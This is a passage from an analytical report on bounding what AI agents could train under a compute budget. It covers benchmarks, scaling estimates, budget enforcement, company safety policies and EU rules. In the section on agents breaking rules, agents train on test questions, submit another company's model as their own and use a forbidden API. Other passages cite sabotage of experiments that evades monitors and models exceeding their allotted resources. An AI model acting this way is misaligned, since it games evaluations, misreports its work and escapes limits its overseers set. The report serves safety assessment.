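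The companies usually spent far more than ten hours of one chip on post-training, so the gap between the agents' models and the official versions reflects both a smaller budget and less skill. A cleaner test would give human experts the same ten hours on one chip.

On single benchmarks, agents have sometimes beaten the companies' official versions of the same models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol trained another base model to 93.5% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for the official version, but its weighted average across benchmarks was lower (36.5%, compared with 44.8%). The official versions have to perform well on many tasks, while the agent trains a separate specialist for each benchmark. A builder that wants one dangerous skill would also train a specialist,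 so the single-benchmark results matter more for a bound than the average does.

However, high scores on BFCL are somewhat suspect. Its public data set has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on them.

### When agents broke the rules

Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the agents' code and data. In an extended round of tests, it flagged 23 cases of contamination, where test questions or close copies had got into the training data. Opus 4.6, the best agent, accounted for 12 of these cases in 84 runs. In one, it copied programming problems from the test and added "_custom" to the function names.

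Other agents submitted models they hadn't trained or used forbidden help with the training. Kimi K2.5 failed several times to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then submitted Alibaba's finished Qwen3-1.7B as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it must not use OpenAI's API to generate training data. More than four hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context.

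Submitting someone else's model is cheating on a benchmark, but the safety claim covers every model the builder can obtain by any means. An agent that downloaded the four official versions would have scored 51.1%, more than twice the best result in March. The measured shortfall therefore exists only under rules that forbid downloading, the easiest method, so a developer can't subtract it from a bound for a builder that is free to download models. The use of OpenAI's API raises the same problem for distillation. Even if a builder is told not to query a teacher, the teacher remains in its starting materials S until the key or the network connection is taken away.

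Training on the test questions distorts the result in the opposite direction, because it raises the score more than the skill. A developer measuring a general skill should discard such runs. But if the danger is an attack on one particular system, an attacker may be able to practise on an exact copy, which would make this kind of training a realistic part of the threat.

### How fast the gap has closed

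Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about six months later. By the time Rank and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the best score was 27.9%.

The team released version 1.2 of the benchmark in September 2026, and in November Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 43.8%. This score isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the new version has six benchmarks and leaves out function calling. Removing function calling from the original results and reweighting the rest puts the official versions at about 48% and the base models at about 8%. Those two figures are estimates, but they allow a rough comparison:

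| Best agent | Score | Official versions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 51.1% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |
| Conference version | 27.9% | 51.1% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, version 1.2, November 2026 | 43.8% | about 48% | about 90% |

If the estimates are right, agents went from closing about 5% of the gap to closing 90% of it in just over a year.

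With a larger budget, agents have closed the gap completely for one model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours. That is about 3,300 GPU-hours, almost exactly the middle budget, and the whole project cost about $12,000 including the agents' inference. The task was harder than PostTrainBench's in one way, because the agents had to produce a single model that was good at six things. They also couldn't call or download a teacher model, and they couldn't see a second set of tests.

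| | Six tests the agents could use | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents used known methods: fine-tuning on public examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning, self-distillation, and merging, which combines the parameters of several trained models. Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public collection of reasoning examples, and they rarely checked whether its answers were correct. After the first 21 hours, every new best model combined training done by several agents.

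Much of that public data came from stronger models, so the agents benefited from distillation even without a teacher model. The result also doesn't show that the agents are ideal builders, because Alibaba's official model is one company's product from July 2025, and a better builder could presumably beat both it and the agents' version. Nobody knows what an ideal builder would score, so every published shortfall is measured against some human team's work.

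### Several skills at once

In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got much less impressive results. Their agents had five rounds to improve a model in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance together. The agents chose a few settings and the training data, which came from Hugging Face, a public library of models and data sets, but the method was always LoRA fine-tuning on examples. Each round allowed at most 15 million tokens. For a model with 4 billion parameters, all five rounds come to no more than about 1.8e18 FLOP, an eighth of the small budget.

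Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, raising scores on questions the agents never saw by an average of 2.3 points over the five domains and three base models. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6, and a third system running DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowered them by 0.3. The largest single gain was 14.8 points in medicine, for a base model that started at 24%. By the last round, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had made all three base models worse at mathematics. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, an earlier round produced a better model than the last round did.

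The two results don't conflict, because Zhou's agents had more than 2,000 times as much compute and could use reinforcement learning. Improving every skill at once is hard with a little fine-tuning, but that should not much reassure a developer worried about one skill. With Qwen3-4B, the best model from Opus 5 gained 6.9 points in programming and lost 4.4 in mathematics, a trade that someone who wanted a hacking model would accept.

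### Training from random parameters

Post-training tests provide little evidence for the from-scratch estimate, because someone else did the pretraining. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents had 20 minutes to train a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters from scratch to the lowest loss they could. Opus 4.6 reached 0.758 bits per byte of text, Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.869, and GPT-5.2 reached 0.970. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments but got no valid results, because it never converted the loss into the right units.

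The 22% difference in loss between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is large. Under the refitted Hoffmann law, cutting the small budget's predicted loss by 22% would take nearly 200 times as much compute. AlphaLab used different text, so that figure is only a rough guide to the scale, but a poor builder can clearly do much worse than a scaling law predicts. Sonnet 4.6 also found a combination of methods that neither the stronger nor the weaker competitor had tried, so testing one builder doesn't show everything a similar one might do.

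Agents have had a harder time improving on training methods that people have already optimised. On a 2025 benchmark that Zhao and colleagues based on the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human contestants' speed-up, even with hints. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system later set a record in the contest itself, cutting the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. Two earlier AI systems had improved the record by 0.9% and 1.3%. These gains are small, but the contestants had already removed most of the waste that was easy to remove. Aster's improvement came from code that used the chips more efficiently, so it helps only a builder whose budget is in dollars.

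*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version of the contest that does measure training efficiency. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, spent several days trying to reduce the number of training steps. They often tested a new optimiser on artificial data before starting a run, which takes almost no compute. A builder with a small compute budget can do a lot of its research this way.

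### Whether the tests drew out the agents' full ability

A shortfall is useful to a developer only if the agent was doing its best. In Rank and colleagues' early runs, many agents stopped long before their ten hours were up. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours. For some later entries, a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped, according to the PostTrainBench website.

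Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 runs of the benchmark. In about a third of them, the agent never began updating a model's parameters. In the others, agents were good at carrying out a plan, including fixing bugs, adjusting settings and cleaning up data, but they almost never changed the plan. The paper counted a switch to a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, and found one in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%).

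The initial plan also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started with full fine-tuning and Codex with lighter methods such as LoRA. Even on AIME, where the scores stayed near zero, no agent switched strategy more than about 11% of the time.

Lim's team then tested what the agent was missing, using Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-1.7B on three benchmarks. They gave the agent a journal for its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent to evaluate its models. This raised the share of the gap it closed from 49% to 75%. But the agent still stuck to its plan, following all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. More reasoning didn't help much on hard problems either. On AIME, 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer.

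A human instruction improved the agent's results. The researchers stopped a run partway through and continued it in two ways: in one version the agent carried on alone, and in the other a person told it to switch strategy. With the same remaining budget, the second version did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. The agent could already carry out the new strategy but had not chosen it.

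This is a serious problem for a bound that assumes the agent will stick with one method, because an attacker can type the same instruction. It matters less if no person is guiding the agent, but newer models may be more willing to switch methods anyway. Zhou's Opus 5.5 agents moved from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and merging without any research advice, though their starter code included all three methods, which may have prompted the switch.

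Better tools can also raise the score. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents standard procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) improved the builder model itself. It collected records of 350 successful training projects, marked the good and bad decisions in each, and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to imitate only the good ones. The table compares such changes. Its rows use different benchmarks and base models, so scores can be compared only within a row.

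| Builder | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenAI's own agent software replaced a general-purpose program | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yu and colleagues' procedures | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same procedures | 12.1 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lim and colleagues' journal, library and evaluator | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning | 36.6 | 48.2 |

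None of these improvements required more chip time to train the model. Tools don't always matter this much. In the multi-day speedrun, the choice of agent software made little difference compared with the noise. Still, a developer who tests a builder with only one ordinary set of tools could easily underestimate its score by ten points.

Average scores also understate what a builder can get, because a builder can do several runs and keep the best. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.3 between runs, and $90 pays for three runs.

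An agent could also do badly on purpose. Gasteiger and colleagues found in 2025 that models can sabotage machine-learning experiments without a simple monitoring model detecting it.

### What a measured shortfall can support

In March 2026, the best agent scored 28 points below the official models. By November, the gap was roughly 5 points on the newer version. Any claim that relied on the 28-point gap would have stopped being true within months, even if the measurements were accurate.

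A shortfall measured on one builder can support a narrower claim, because a released model's weights don't improve unless someone trains them. But the builder's tools and instructions can improve after the test, and so can the public data it learns from. The developer would have to test the builder with the best available tools and expert directions, and repeat the test as the tools improve. If outsiders can fine-tune the builder, the developer would also have to fine-tune it before testing. The test would have to measure the dangerous skill through a safe proxy, since slow improvement at mathematics doesn't rule out fast improvement at hacking.

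The claim is safer if the bound still assumes an ideal builder and the agent's shortfall counts only as extra margin. A developer might reasonably make an exception for a very weak builder such as GPT-5.1-mini, which couldn't calculate its own score in AlphaLab. That failure is reason enough to doubt that it could train a dangerous model by itself, even without a precise scaling law.

Cost also limits how much a developer can measure. At the small budget, a full set of 28 PostTrainBench runs costs about $840 in chip time, and three sets cost about $2,500. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) uses a 30-billion-parameter model and up to 24 hours on eight GPUs, or nearly $600 a run at H100 prices. The most ambitious tests announced so far, from OpenRSI, would take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours each, and the largest would cost about $63,000. A single attempt at the large budget costs $2 million, about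 30 times as much, and a developer has no measured shortfall to subtract at that scale.

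## Assembling the bound: a worked example and its assumptions

A developer can now estimate what a builder could train from random parameters, with better algorithms, with a teacher, or from a downloaded model. To turn these estimates into one claim that other people can check, the developer can follow six steps:

1. Fix the threshold T, the budget B and the starting materials S, and date the claim.
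2. Compute the from-scratch estimate.
3. Work out each correction separately, along with any combination a builder could realistically use.
4. Take the highest result.
5. Add a margin and set an expiry date.
6. List the assumptions and the events that would void them.

The developer has to set the threshold T before it knows the other numbers, because otherwise it could set T just above them. A vague threshold gives the developer the same freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies. All 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

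### The three budgets in one table

T is a test score, while most of the estimates are in FLOP. The developer can link the two by finding C_T, the least training compute with which anyone has produced a model that reaches T. Suppose the developer runs a safe hacking test on existing models, all with good post-training, and finds that C_T is 1e23 FLOP (an invented figure). At $3 per H100-hour, that much compute would cost about $210,000.

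The table gives the compute behind the best model the builder could get by each route, with a real model of similar compute in brackets. The second column allows for two years of algorithmic improvement, at 3× a year for the small budget and 6× a year (the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate) for the other two. The third assumes someone has already stored a teacher's probabilities. The fourth gives the compute a company spent on a model the builder can download.

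| Budget | From scratch | With better algorithms | With a teacher | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ($30) | 1.4e19 (GPT-2 124M: 7e18) | 1.3e20 (GPT-3 125M: 2.3e20) | 1e20 (GPT-3 125M: 2.3e20); written answers: no law | 3.5e24 (Qwen2.5-32B); gain from fine-tuning: no law |
| Middle ($10,000) | 4.7e21 (GPT-3 2.7B: 4.8e21) | 1.7e23 (Model D: 1.7e23) | 4.7e21 to 1e22 (GPT-3 6.7B: 1.2e22); written answers: no law | 3.8e25 (Llama 3.1 405B); gain from fine-tuning: no law |
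| Large ($2 million) | 1e24 (Qwen3-4B: 9e23) | 3.6e25 (Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8e25) | No law | 3.8e25 (Llama 3.1 405B); gain from fine-tuning: no law |

The GPT-3 entries are smaller versions that OpenAI trained alongside the main model in 2020. Model D, one of the European Commission's worked examples, is an unnamed language model with 1.5 billion parameters. These comparisons give only a sense of scale, because a builder with 4.7e21 FLOP today should do better than OpenAI did with the same compute in 2020, and because OpenAI trained GPT-3 125M on far more text than suits its size.

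"No law" means nobody has fitted a formula that covers the case. At the large budget, the student would be nearly eight times the size of the largest model in the distillation experiments. The upper figure for the middle budget with a teacher is also an extrapolation, because it assumes a better teacher than any in those experiments. In the last column, the developer has to measure the gain from fine-tuning case by case.

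### Which correction dominates

If the builder can download models, open weights matter most at the small and middle budgets. They multiply the compute behind the small-budget model by 250,000, compared with 9 for better algorithms and about 7 for a teacher model. At the middle budget, the factor is about 8,000. The builder could rent, for about 40 hours, enough chips to update all of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters.

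These factors are somewhat too high, because both downloaded models date from 2024. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a company using today's training methods could match them with a tenth of the compute or less. Dividing the factors by about ten still leaves open weights far ahead at the small and middle budgets. At the large budget, a two-year-old open model saves less compute than two years of algorithmic progress. But a builder with $2 million wouldn't choose a model that old, since it could start from a recent one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

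If the builder can't download anything, better algorithms matter most at the middle and large budgets. At the small budget, they help about as much as a teacher does if the teacher's stored outputs are on the builder's machine.

### Why the corrections do not multiply

Multiplying all three corrections for the small budget gives 9 × 7 × 250,000, or about 16 million. At that rate, $30 would buy the equivalent of 2.2e26 FLOP, more than twice the compute of the trillion-parameter model in Buhl and colleagues' example. The result is absurd because the multiplication counts the same gains several times. Qwen2.5-32B already includes the improvements in algorithms and data made by 2024, and some estimates of yearly progress include distillation. A teacher also helps less as the student's own training improves, so its factor of 7 would be smaller for a student already trained with better algorithms.

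But taking only the highest single correction can be too optimistic. Muennighoff's group combined a downloaded open-weight model with a teacher's answers, and the result was much better at mathematics than the downloaded model alone. The developer should measure such a combination as one recipe, starting from the downloaded model's actual score.

Even when nobody has measured how a set of gains combine, their product is useful as a pessimistic check. For the small budget without downloads, the gains from better algorithms and a teacher multiply to 63, which makes the budget equivalent to 8.8e20 FLOP. This is less than a hundredth of C_T, so the developer doesn't need to know how much the two gains overlap.

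### Choosing a margin and an expiry date

In the example, the small-budget claim holds if the builder can't download models. The large-budget claim already fails because the builder can afford ten times C_T. The middle-budget claim holds now but fails within two years, when better algorithms would make $10,000 worth 1.7e23 FLOP.

C_T comes from models that people have already trained, so someone might reach T with less. The scaling law has the same weakness. A margin m covers these errors, and a yearly rate g covers future progress. If C_now is the effective compute the builder could reach today, the claim lasts for:

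> years = log(C_T / (m × C_now)) / log(g)

A margin of 10 is reasonable for the small and middle budgets. It allows a factor of about 3 for a builder that tunes everything to one skill and another 3 for errors in the fit. The large budget would need more, because the difference between two published fits is worth a factor of 20 at that scale. With C_T at 1e23 FLOP and no downloads or teacher, the claims last this long:

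| Yearly gain in efficiency | Small budget | Middle budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.0 years | 8 months |
| 6× | 3.7 years | 5 months |
| 16× | 2.4 years | 3 months |
| 60× | 1.6 years | 2 months |

The developer should use the fastest rate that the evidence can't rule out. For a small model trained without help from stronger ones, 16× a year is pessimistic, so a claim that lasts two years is defensible. At the middle budget, 16× is harder to rule out, and a claim that lasts three months may not be worth making.

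A developer who uses the central rate has to put the uncertainty into the margin instead. The difference between 3× and 16× a year grows to a factor of 28 over two years, but only 2.3 over six months. A claim that expires sooner can therefore have a much smaller margin, and frequent renewal is an easy way to avoid arguing about the rate.

Rates can also change while the claim still holds. Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly rate, so 3× becomes 9× and the small-budget claim lasts three years instead of six. If the rate starts at 16×, the claim lasts 1.2 years instead of 2.4.

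If the builder can download models, the claim expires when an open model is close enough to T for fine-tuning to raise it to T. Open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking, so the claim could expire within months of the first closed model reaching T. The developer should use the earliest expiry date among all the routes open to the builder.

Writing an expiry date into the claim also fits older safety practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace maintain a safety case from early development until they retire the system. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on release. Clymer and colleagues ask for a new assessment whenever a developer extends the deployment, and for auditors who can withdraw approval at any time. But they also want to turn safety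 cases into fixed standards where possible, which Feakins and colleagues reject as too rigid. That is a good objection for a compute bound, because the same number of FLOP can train a better model every year.

### What the claim assumes

| Assumption | What would void it |
|---|---|
| The builder has no weights except its own | A network connection, or a model left on the disk |
| The builder has no outside teacher | A working API key, or a stored data set of a stronger model's answers |
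| C_T is the least compute that reaches T | Someone publishes a model that reaches T with less |
| Efficiency grows by at most g a year | A new recipe that beats the predicted curve by more than the margin |
| The test detects narrow models | A model that fails the test but succeeds at a closely related real task |
| The built model gets as many attempts as the task allows | Better tools, or a cheaper way to pick out the successful attempt |
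| All copies of the builder together spend at most B | Extra money, extra chips, or progress saved from one run to the next |

Someone has to watch for these events. A developer can check for API keys before the builder starts, but noticing a new recipe takes regular reading and occasional test runs. Whoever makes the claim should name the person responsible and specify what happens to the builder in the meantime.

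### Whether the budget holds

A builder that starts with $30 could increase its budget by doing small paid jobs, getting more money from a user, or finding a password to a larger account. If it gained $30 a day, it would have the middle budget in 11 months. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI evaluation went beyond the resources allotted to them, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*.

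Extra money becomes more dangerous as training gets cheaper. Training a model at C_T costs about $210,000 today. In two years, it would cost about $23,000 if costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, or about $820 if they fall by a factor of 16. The small-budget claim could therefore be correct for a $30 budget and still fail if one user gave the builder access to a credit card.

**Many copies.** Companies run thousands or millions of copies of a popular model at once. If each copy has the small budget, about 340 copies together have the middle budget, about 70,000 have the large budget, and a million have 14 times the large budget. Clymer and colleagues recommend analysing the parts of an AI system separately and then looking for harm that the parts could cause together. Here that means setting B for all the copies combined, unless the developer can keep them from cooperating.

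Copies on separate machines can't easily train one model together, because they would have to exchange parameter updates constantly over slow connections. They could instead each produce part of a training set, or train separate models and merge the parameters, as the agents in *Athanor* did. They can also share experimental results to avoid wasting compute on the same bad ideas.

A limit per session is weak if the builder can save its work between sessions. A builder that spends $30 a day and continues training from the previous day's parameters would put more than the middle budget into one model within a year. Deleting the parameters after each session prevents this, but the builder can still improve its training recipe if it keeps notes.

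Even completely separate runs add risk. If each has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous model, and the chances are independent, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The developer should therefore state the probability for the whole deployment. The chances won't be fully independent in practice, since copies of one builder tend to choose similar plans. This lowers the total probability somewhat but makes it harder to estimate.

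To enforce the budget, the developer can use a prepaid account that shuts down when the money runs out, keep payment details away from the builder, and block the builder's network access. It should also check whether the builder can run code on the chips that serve it, because those chips can train models too. Several independent limits are better than one, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with a car that has a separate brake for each wheel. But the limits aren't independent if one stolen administrator password can remove them all.

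A claim that holds only because an enforced budget stops the builder from spending more than $30 is partly a control argument, since a pure inability argument has to hold without such limits. The developer therefore needs a red team, at least as skilled as the builder, to try to get around the limits. A model too weak to hack into another company's servers may still be able to persuade an employee to raise its quota.

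### Compute triggers in company frameworks

AI companies' safety policies often set a schedule for testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists concrete timelines for evaluations as a common element. A few policies have used compute to decide when a new test is due.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which the company measured by performance on automated tests in risky domains. The other was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related techniques. Anthropic tracked these by elapsed time because it had no good way to measure their effect.

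A trigger based on effective compute is much better than one based on raw FLOP at detecting a fine-tune that uses little compute. A low-compute technique of the kind Davidson and colleagues surveyed could push a model past the fourfold limit on effective compute, and the company could detect this by testing the resulting model. The 10% buffer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would miss it because it counts only raw FLOP.

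However, the trigger applied to Anthropic's own models. If one of them trained a different model for a customer, the original's test scores wouldn't change and no new assessment would be due. The policy did include an allowance for people modifying a model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or stealing it, though it described such effects as very hard to estimate. That allowance covers changes to the tested model, not other models it might train.

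Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't use a compute multiple to set the timing of risk analyses. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For some riskier internal models, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. This schedule is frequent enough for the example's middle-budget claim only if efficiency grows by about 3× a year, in which case the claim lasts eight months. At 6× a year the claim lasts five months and at 16× only three, so it could expire before the next report is due. A model built by a customer isn't an Anthropic release, so the reports would cover it only if Anthropic chose to discuss that danger.

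Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels, which suit a safety claim better than compute does because T is also a capability level. But they help only if someone tests the built model or predicts its score.

### The European one-third rule

European Union law imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

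None of the three reference budgets would pass that test with Qwen2.5-32B. A third of its training compute is about 1.2e24 FLOP. The small budget is more than 80,000 times too small, and the middle one about 250 times. The large budget would allow further training equal to 29% of the original compute, just under the limit. Muennighoff's $21 fine-tune had a large effect but used far less compute than the limit.

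If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit. The limit is a third of 1e25 FLOP (about $7 million at H100 prices) if the original model is in the most heavily regulated class, and a third of 1e23 FLOP (about $70,000) otherwise. A cheap fine-tune uses less compute than either limit.

The Commission sensibly chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra text takes more compute for a big model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would treat the two differently. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and expects more to do so later. The rule determines who has to write documentation and assess risks. It isn't designed to detect dangerous fine-tunes, and a modification below the one-third limit may still change the model significantly.

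The underlying legal question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes this as a case-by-case assessment, so a regulator could in principle treat a small but dangerous fine-tune as a significant change. But the law covers models placed on the European market. An attacker who trains a model for private use won't notify anyone, and neither will a builder acting on its own.

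The count also largely omits distillation because it excludes the teacher's training. A student model could therefore acquire much of a heavily regulated model's skill while staying far below 1e25 FLOP.

The guidelines also let a company try to show that its model is not among the most advanced even though it passes 1e25 FLOP, which is closer to the argument of a compute bound. The Commission invites benchmark results as evidence, including forecasts "based on scaling analyses". The company has the burden of proof, and its safeguards don't count. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, the company has to notify it again. All three conditions could also apply to a bound on built models.

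The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 1e25 threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

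### Questions for a reviewer

Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system, for reviewers to read next to the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. Whichever format is used, the reviewer needs somebody who is trying to break the bound. These questions are a good place to start:

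1. Did the developer fix T before computing anything else, and could a model with only the dangerous skill pass the test?
2. Which published model does best on that test for its training compute, and did the developer include it when estimating C_T?
3. Who searched the builder's machine for weights, data sets and keys, and when will they search it again?
4. Does B cover every copy of the builder over the whole deployment, including the chips it runs on?
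5. What happens when the builder reaches its limit, and has a red team tried to get it more?
6. Which combinations of routes did the developer test together, and which did it only assume were harmless?
7. Where no scaling law applies, how skilled was the team that measured the gain, and how many recipes did it try?
8. At what yearly rate of progress would the claim fail before its expiry date? A developer can always defend an assumed rate, so it is more useful to ask for the rate that breaks the claim.
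9. How likely does the developer think it is that the bound is wrong, and who can stop the deployment if it turns out to be?
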